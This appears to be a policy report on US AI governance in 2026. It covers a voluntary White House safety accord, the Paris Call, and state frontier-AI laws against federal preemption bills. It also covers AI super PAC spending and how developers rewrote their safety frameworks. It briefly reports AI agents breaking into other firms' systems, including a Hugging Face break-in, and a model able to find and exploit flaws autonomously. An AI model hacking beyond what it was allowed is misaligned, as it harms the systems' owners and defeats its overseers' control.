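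Missing a deadline carries no penalty, as Faisal notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), describes the whole accord as "nonbinding". Illinois law, by contrast, requires annual outside audits of large developers from 2028.

### Whether a broken promise could still cost something

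Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to a Newsweek commentary summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), morality is a strange tool for regulating corporate boardrooms and a technology that has no concept of it. The accord may have slightly more legal force than this criticism suggests, though its signers probably didn't intend that.

Ferguson's FTC could bring a deception case against a company that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor. But when Trump listed the bodies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, not the FTC. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who can also sue over false statements that affect the share price. Both kinds of case are strongest against a clear factual claim, so a company would face more legal risk for inventing an auditor than for hiring a weak one.

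Plaintiffs could also cite the accord in lawsuits about actual harm. OpenAI already faces a proposed class action over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs rely on a Californian law against unauthorised computer access. In a similar case in future, lawyers could point out that the developer had promised in writing to ensure that its models didn't hack in unintended ways. A court wouldn't have to treat the promise as a legal duty, but might accept it as evidence of what a careful company should do. This possibility gives companies a reason to take the accord seriously and to keep the next one vague.

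### The case for the accord

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" that "the whole industry could come to". The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) also quoted Pichai calling the moment "historic and consequential". Huang said the developers were "moving together as one" and saw no conflict between innovation and safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quoted David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, as writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

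There is a good argument for having six developers sign on the same afternoon, since each would rather its rivals went first on safety. The accord took five days, while a statute might have taken years and could have failed. Two weeks before the signing, the people who signed had publicly disagreed about whether AI was moving too fast.

The accord probably also matters more for some companies than for others. OpenAI and Anthropic had already accepted embedded evaluators, so an outside auditor is a small addition for them. Meta and SpaceX had made no such promise in September. The accord could lead them to let an outsider seriously examine their controls, which two weeks of essays and interviews had not done.

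A voluntary system can also help prepare for a mandatory one. By the time Congress wants to write a law, six companies should have some experience with which audits find real faults, what they cost, and who can do them competently. Lawmakers could then require the practices that worked. The accord's passage on future laws would make it somewhat awkward for a signer to call those practices unworkable.

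### The case against it

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks self-policing isn't enough. He told NPR that reducing the harm would take "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" among developers, since the American people bear the consequences of unsafe decisions. Duball noted that the White House had announced no way to enforce the commitments.

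Pascal's point about race dynamics is the most damaging, because it undercuts the best argument for the accord. In the race models, a shared minimum standard helps only if each company can see that its rivals are keeping to it. Under the accord, Meta's auditor reports to Meta's board and Google's auditor reports to Google's. Google wouldn't know if Meta's controls were poor, and if it suspected they were, it would have the same reason to cut corners as before. Publishing a short summary of each audit would fix much of this with little downside. Sending the summaries to the task force would help less, since its members could keep them private.

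The other main worry is how the accord was drafted. A company that writes its own terms will tend to choose ones it can easily meet, and Zuckerberg's draft requires nothing that would delay a product. That doesn't show bad faith, since he may sincerely believe that internal controls and liability are enough, and a stricter draft might not have won six signatures in five days. But the customers and the firms whose systems AI agents had broken into weren't at the lunch, and nobody has reported that Zuckerberg sent them the draft.

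Amodei seems to hold both views. He signed the accord and, like Zuckerberg, called it "a start". He also said that ways of dealing with AI's "very real risks" were "still under discussion", and in November he outlined a binding law. For Zuckerberg, the next step would be more commitments of the same sort. The accord's wording on future laws is loose enough for both to sign it.

### The Paris Call

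Some of the signers made more promises six weeks later, on 9 November, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, as did Microsoft, which had stayed out of the White House accord. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

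The Paris Call's signers promise to alert each other to serious incidents, which goes further than the accord. But the Call is weaker on outside checks, which it requires only "where appropriate", and it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside scrutiny under both agreements, while Meta, whose chief executive drafted the accord, has promised it only under that one.

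## Congress, state laws and campaign money

The accord's signers wrote that it might make sense to turn its steps into law. California already had such a law, and New York and Illinois have passed their own. Most of the companies would prefer a single federal law, and much of the argument in Congress is about what they should accept in return.

### Federal duties in exchange for preemption

A federal law can set a floor, which every developer must meet and states may exceed, or a ceiling, which bars states from adding requirements on the subjects the law covers. Only a ceiling gives the companies preemption, and some of them would accept federal duties, such as publishing safety plans or paying for audits, to get it.

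Suppose a developer spends $4 million a year complying with three overlapping state laws and expects new laws in other states to raise this to $10 million. A federal ceiling, which would replace the state laws, would save it $4 million a year compared with what it expects if compliance cost $6 million. A federal floor with the same duties would save it nothing, because the state laws would still apply. The developer may therefore support the federal duties if they preempt state laws but oppose them otherwise.

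If an AI company expected no further state laws, even a federal standard that states could not exceed would cost it more than it pays now. State legislators can therefore make federal duties more likely by passing strict laws, even if Congress later overrides those laws.

The main argument for a federal ceiling on state AI rules is that people in all fifty states use the same models, so one large state can end up setting policy for voters who never elected its legislature. The main argument against it is that Congress rarely passes AI laws, so if a federal standard proved too weak, states could not strengthen it and Congress might take years to do so. An expiry date on preemption is one possible compromise.

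### The three state laws

The state laws are fairly similar, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Most duties apply to large developers, which California and New York define as those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a frontier safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect model weights and decide whether to use a model internally. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

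| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
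| Regular filings on ownership | No | Yes | Yes |

New York has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, made it the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The fines are small for the leading companies. At its third-quarter sales rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. But the laws make some voluntary promises enforceable. A company that ignores its published safety framework can now face legal action by a state attorney general as well as bad publicity.

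### The moratorium and the executive order

Congress first tried preemption without offering much in return. In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, without creating any federal safety duties in their place. Its supporters tried a five-year version, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), but that attempt also failed.

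President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. Under the order, states with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money.

A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. To block one, the Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. Congress has not passed a frontier-safety statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has opposed each federal preemption attempt since December 2025 on similar grounds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

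Musk's xAI sued Colorado over its AI law, which deals with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, and the Justice Department backed the suit. Even a complete victory would leave the frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois in force.

The order doesn't seem to have deterred many states. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

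### The White House offers a trade

On 20 March 2026 the White House (2026) published a framework for a federal law, asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". The law would stop states from regulating AI development or penalising a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI.

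The framework contained very little to replace the state safety laws. It recommended that Congress rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal rulemaking body. For frontier models, it recommended only that national security agencies have the technical skill to understand them and plan for their risks, partly by consulting developers. Under the framework, a company would probably have escaped SB 53's main duties without taking on equivalent federal ones.

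In June the administration also offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act (which deals with AI copies of people's voices and faces) and federal age verification in return for preemption (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). This could win over members of Congress who care most about children or performers. But it would trade away state rules on catastrophic risk for federal rules on other subjects, so the deal would still favor frontier developers. Free speech groups objected to the offer for other reasons.

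### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a more even trade in their 269-page Great American AI Act. For three years, their June discussion draft would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) sorted state laws into three groups:

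- **Made federal:** the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws.
- **Displaced:** California's requirement to publish summaries of training data, and part of its law on watermarking AI-generated content.
- **Preserved:** rules on how people deploy and use AI, product liability claims, and general laws on subjects such as civil rights and privacy.

The second group can be hard to tell from the third. A state could still regulate how a company offers a chatbot to children. But the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that if the state's rule forced the company to retrain the model, a court might treat it as regulation of development.

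The draft would have replaced the state safety laws with federal rules requiring large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and hire a licensed private organisation to check their work every six months. State attorneys general could have helped enforce these rules. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with its current $15 million, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

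The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

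The Institute for Law & AI thought Congress shouldn't pass the draft as written but called it the best federal attempt so far. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. It also saw the recent export control on Fable 5 as a reason to deal with such risks through a proper statute.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced part of it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. Capitol Releases reported that they had narrowed the preemption and won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June version.

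The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer. Each tier also has the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has started training a model that uses more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass an annual audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
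| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Retain a licensed organisation to assess its safety measures continuously |

The bill counts spending over the previous 36 months. OpenAI and Anthropic would easily fall into the top tier. A small company that rented enough computing power to train one frontier model would face only the lightest duties, so the bill would be a poor way to raise start-ups' costs.

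The licensed organisations would have to judge whether a company's controls are good enough, which is harder than the job of the White House accord's auditors, who only check that controls are "operating as intended". But the bill defines good enough as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with an expected benefit of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage could pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion, even though most people would find the risk unacceptable.

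The computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations can also miss very capable models, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power. The bill would let a new under secretary of commerce raise the threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it.

The bill would also let the secretary of commerce stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The secretary would have to give reasons for each order. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

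No federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way, which would give developers some protection against orders like the unpublished one against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. But an official might still give a different reason for an export control. The companies would also be accepting a power that could cost them far more than an audit, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for ignoring an order.

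### What the states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. It isn't clear how the word "new" would affect laws that states have already passed, and lawyers would probably argue about it. The newer version covers fewer subjects than the June draft but could last much longer, since the summary mentions no expiry date and preemption under the draft would have ended after three years.

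Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The second objection is serious because employees sometimes know about problems that a company hides from its auditors. California and Illinois already protect these employees. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the bill, argued in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that "the window to get AI policy right is closing".

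In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a stricter bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Reuters reporting summarised by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were also pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their own bill.

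| Federal attempt | What it would preempt | What would replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most state regulation of AI, for ten years and later five | No federal safety duties |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Nothing by itself; it led to lawsuits and threats to funding | Nothing |
| White House framework, March 2026 | State rules on AI development, and other laws it considers too burdensome | Existing regulators and industry standards |
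| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | Published plans, incident reports and licensed verifiers |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New state duties on transparency, audits and incidents | Tiered duties and emergency orders |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty of care and power to block models |

### What the companies have asked for

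OpenAI has offered to accept more federal oversight over time. In March 2025, its proposals for the federal AI Action Plan asked for relief from state rules and offered voluntary cooperation with the government. That would have required little new from OpenAI, since it already had a federal testing agreement. By September 2026, it was calling for mandatory national safety requirements. The growing number of state laws probably made a federal deal more attractive, but OpenAI had also just had a very public safety failure at Hugging Face.

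In its 2025 submission, Google asked the federal government to preempt state rules on frontier AI development. It has since proposed that an industry-backed body check safety audits under federal supervision.

Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium and endorsed SB 53 before California passed it. The company was already publishing much of what SB 53 requires, so endorsing it wasn't a great sacrifice. Anthropic wants Congress to pass strong safeguards before preempting state law. Amodei's November outline for legislation goes well beyond any of the three state laws because it would limit the speed of AI development.

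Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives prefer to rely on liability and market forces, have asked for the least regulation. In December 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned that state-by-state rules would bring the industry to a halt. Both companies would gain most from the preemption clause in a federal deal, and they would probably want to concede less for it than OpenAI or Anthropic would.

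### Lobbyists and super PACs

Meta reported spending $24.4 million on federal lobbying in 2024, compared with $1.76 million for OpenAI and $720,000 for Anthropic. But Meta also lobbies on social media, privacy and antitrust. Federal disclosures don't divide a company's spending by bill, so they don't show how much any company has spent on preemption.

The companies' executives and investors have also put money into super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. There are two main networks:

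| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook | Stronger safeguards |
| Known backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Dario Amodei ($1 million); Anthropic, through a related nonprofit |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

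Most of these figures come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Brockman's donations are personal, so they don't commit OpenAI to everything Leading the Future does. But both organizations want a national standard, and they disagree mainly about how strict it should be.

Anthropic has spent $40 million on the fight over AI regulation, Earle reported. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company gave money to Public First Action, the nonprofit related to the second network, on condition that the group not use it for elections. A gift with this condition can still increase a group's election spending. If a group has $10 million for elections and $10 million for other campaigning, a restricted gift of $10 million can pay for all the other campaigning and free the group's own money for elections. Whether Public First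 Action did this is unknown.

Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The network did not respond to The Intercept, which first reported the story.

### How their candidates did

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate races, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker cited by Stan. The largest share went to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Leading the Future wanted to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act.

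Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the defeat did not give Leading the Future a candidate who opposed regulation. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", but Leading the Future may still have frightened other legislators.

As voters grew angrier about data centres and jobs, the networks became more cautious. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

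The competitive race on which the network spent most was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it put $4.8 million into supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either AI network had lost. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

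White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found a similar pattern. Of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election, the side that AI and cryptocurrency groups supported lost nine. But her figures don't show the results of AI spending alone, because they combine the two industries and cryptocurrency groups put much more money into close races.

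### What money can buy

A super PAC's record of wins and losses is a poor measure of its influence. If it backs 20 candidates in safe seats and three in close races, and only one of those three wins, it can advertise a 91% success rate even though 20 of its 21 winners would have won anyway. Losses can also mislead, because in a good year for Democrats many Republicans in close races would lose no matter who paid for their advertising.

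Steven Levitt partly avoided this problem in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994) by studying House races in which the same two candidates had faced each other before, so that differences in their appeal mostly cancelled out. An extra $100,000, in 1990 prices, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reached a similar conclusion about campaign contact and advertising in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). They combined 49 field experiments and estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They found larger effects in primaries, where voters can't simply choose by party. The AI groups spent most of their money in primaries, where it had the best chance of working. Even so, Bores's defeat doesn't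 show that the attacks on him worked, because his supporters at Public First spent nearly twice as much.

In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of whether campaign contributions influence how members of Congress vote. In roughly three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite effect to the one expected.

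Donors seem to get more attention. In an experiment, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. When an office learned that the visitors were donors, senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often.

These studies mostly cover ordinary contributions, not a super PAC's threat to spend $8 million against one person. Such a threat can work without any spending, because a legislator may quietly drop a bill, and there is no record of the bills legislators decided not to write. On this evidence, AI money probably buys access and may discourage some opponents, but it hasn't bought the industry a preemption law. Sam Altman seemed to agree in October, when he said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

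### The next Congress

Democrats won control of Congress in November, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). They could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a 19 November letter from Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026).

John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen during the race for majority leader. He asked for a plan on the first day of the new Congress that would support outside evaluators, address cyber and biological risks, and hold AI companies accountable. He also suggested a select committee on AI and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that other Senate Democrats were also debating how to set rules quickly.

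Democrats will still need Republican votes. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so 56 Democrats would have to find four more. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the House and 67 votes in the Senate, 11 of them from Republicans. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation in September. Since he wants to preempt state AI laws, Democrats could try to trade preemption for federal requirements for AI companies that he would otherwise veto, but many Democrats dislike preemption.

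Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. As of September, the FRONTIER Act had only been referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The New York and Illinois laws will be in force by then. Once the companies have paid to comply with them, a federal law with similar duties will cost little extra. Preemption will also save the companies less on existing laws, so its value will depend more on what they expect other states to do.

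## Has competition weakened the companies' safety commitments?

The state laws make large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish, but each company still decides most of what its framework promises. Critics often say that competition has already made these promises meaningless. Assessing that claim requires distinguishing between rewriting a promise to require less, breaking one that is still in force, and keeping one despite losing time or money. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all rewritten promises to require less since 2023, but Anthropic and OpenAI have also sacrificed significant time or money to keep some.

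### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It committed the company to having stricter safeguards ready if a model reached a certain level of danger, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer quotes the company's original explanation that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind.

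Anthropic loosened many details over the next two years but kept the pause. In October 2024 it extended the time between full evaluations from three months to six. In March 2025 it stopped promising to define the tests for the next safety level before it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it decided that these didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic said such thefts contributed little to the dangers it was guarding against.

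A footnote in the October 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. The company's promise to pause was therefore not quite as absolute as many people remember.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, calls it the most significant update yet. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The stronger safeguards are mostly in the recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

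The company still promises to delay in some situations, which depend on whether a model is "highly capable". In version 3.0, that meant the model could double the recent speed of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
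| Every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's policy does not cover a close race in which one competitor is careless. If three of Anthropic's four closest rivals had excellent safeguards and the fourth had none, the policy would not require Anthropic to wait. This is also the most likely situation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart".

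In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and say so if its models pose significant risks. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments".

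After readers complained that the new text was unclear, Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this was right. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, still current in early December, says Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even where no promise requires it, which leaves the company free to decide not to pause.

Anthropic seems to have rewritten its commitments rather than broken them, although Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers believe it broke them. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, it explained the change publicly, and nobody has shown that it had already trained a model that the old rule would have stopped. But people relied on the promise because they expected it to hold when it became inconvenient, and a promise gives them little assurance if the company can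 withdraw it shortly before then.

The inconvenient moment may have come soon afterwards. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this.

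The 2025 policy had a similar threshold that triggered required safeguards. Nobody can say whether it would have forced Anthropic to stop, partly because the company had left the highest safety levels largely undefined. But the February rewrite removed a real constraint less than nine months before it might have applied.

### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. In the policy itself, the company follows the reasoning of the race model, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

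However, Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It weakened its promise because it expected a rival's reckless release to force it to act, and it did not name one that already had.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy:

- **Unclear tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't prove that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.
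- **An "anti-regulatory political climate".** Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. It found that federal officials cared more about competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards that one company can't build alone.** The research organisation RAND had described a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and judged it "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

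The problem with the tests was real, but it didn't require Anthropic to give up the pause. The company had already dealt with uncertainty cautiously by applying the stricter safeguards when it couldn't rule out the danger, and it could have kept doing so.

The argument about impossible safeguards is better, but although it sounds technical, it also depends largely on competition. A company that promises to stop until it has a safeguard nobody can build may have to stop for years. This would be so harmful mainly because competitors would carry on. Without competitors, a long pause would still delay the benefits of AI, but it would not let a less careful company take the lead.

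Government pressure probably doesn't explain the new policy, even though it took effect on the same day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates one of the roadmap's first goals to 19 February, so the work had begun before the meeting. The dispute with the Pentagon was about surveillance and weapons, and Anthropic refused to change its position on those.

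Legal risk may also have played a part. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers that don't follow their published frameworks, which gives companies a reason to publish only promises they are sure they can keep. This explanation is less convincing for Anthropic, which doesn't mention it and handles its duties under the California law mostly through a separate compliance document. Legal risk could matter more as other states start to enforce similar laws.

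### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023. In that first version, the company could not develop a model any further if its risk was still "critical" after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework and added an adjustment clause. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the clause reads, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first:

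- confirm that the risks in the outside world had really changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- assess that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The idea behind this is sensible. Suppose 100 people want AI to help them with a cyberattack, and all of them can already use a rival's unprotected model. OpenAI's strict safeguards would then stop hardly anyone while getting in the way of honest customers. But if only 20 of the 100 can use the rival's model, loosening OpenAI's safeguards could help the other 80. OpenAI itself would judge which situation it was in, while under pressure to compete with the rival.

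The condition that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's adds little protection. If the rival's safeguards blocked 20% of misuse and OpenAI's blocked 90%, OpenAI could drop to 30% and still meet the condition. Most of the protection would have to come from the condition on overall risk.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause, among them Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment under it. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's change because OpenAI can use the clause only after a rival releases something dangerous.

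The same update made OpenAI's testing for political disinformation optional, another of the complaints in Fortune's report. OpenAI has since listed "harmful manipulation" among the risks it assesses in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which exists to meet specific regulatory obligations. In this case, the law seems to have brought back some of what the company had dropped from its voluntary policy.

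The Decoder noted that the update followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competition could explain this, but OpenAI was also automating more of its tests, and automated tests can be both faster and better. We can't tell from a review's length whether it was rushed, though it is worrying if outside testers get less time with a more capable model.

### How OpenAI changed its rules in 2026

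OpenAI's later changes mostly went in the other direction. In August it announced that it would rewrite the framework again because most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's tighter safeguards to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might have critically dangerous hacking abilities.

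By September OpenAI had concluded that Astra could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had put in its critical category, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

On 28 September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally this would be a **safety case**, an evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as in those industries. In November OpenAI said it had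 introduced safety cases, along with reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to the public.

None of these changes was a concession to competitors, and the company's explanations are believable, since the break-in and Astra's abilities were both new facts. Still, rewriting a framework just as a model reaches its top category carries some risk. If the new version allows something the old one would have stopped, OpenAI should have to explain why.

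Who applies the rules also matters. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Google DeepMind's conditions

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the February 2025 version, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did something similar. It reasoned that one company's safeguards do little for society if the others don't have them.

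This condition is looser than OpenAI's because Google DeepMind can hold back on safeguards without a rival first releasing a dangerous model, and the company didn't attach a similar list of steps. But in September 2025 it expanded the framework to cover harmful manipulation and the danger that models might resist human control, and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

In the same month that it added the condition, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika, cited a "global competition" for AI leadership and said democracies should lead. The competitors in this case were mainly other countries, but the change also made it easier for Google to sell to the Pentagon.

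Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a safety policy that allowed it to take fewer precautions if its rivals did. The companies may have influenced one another or reached the same conclusion separately. Either way, each has told the others that it might not keep to its own standard alone, which weakens the trust that cooperation depends on.

### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

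*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and three co-authors, used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on the eight commitments made to the Biden White House in 2023. The scores were based on what the companies had publicly disclosed. The average was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%.

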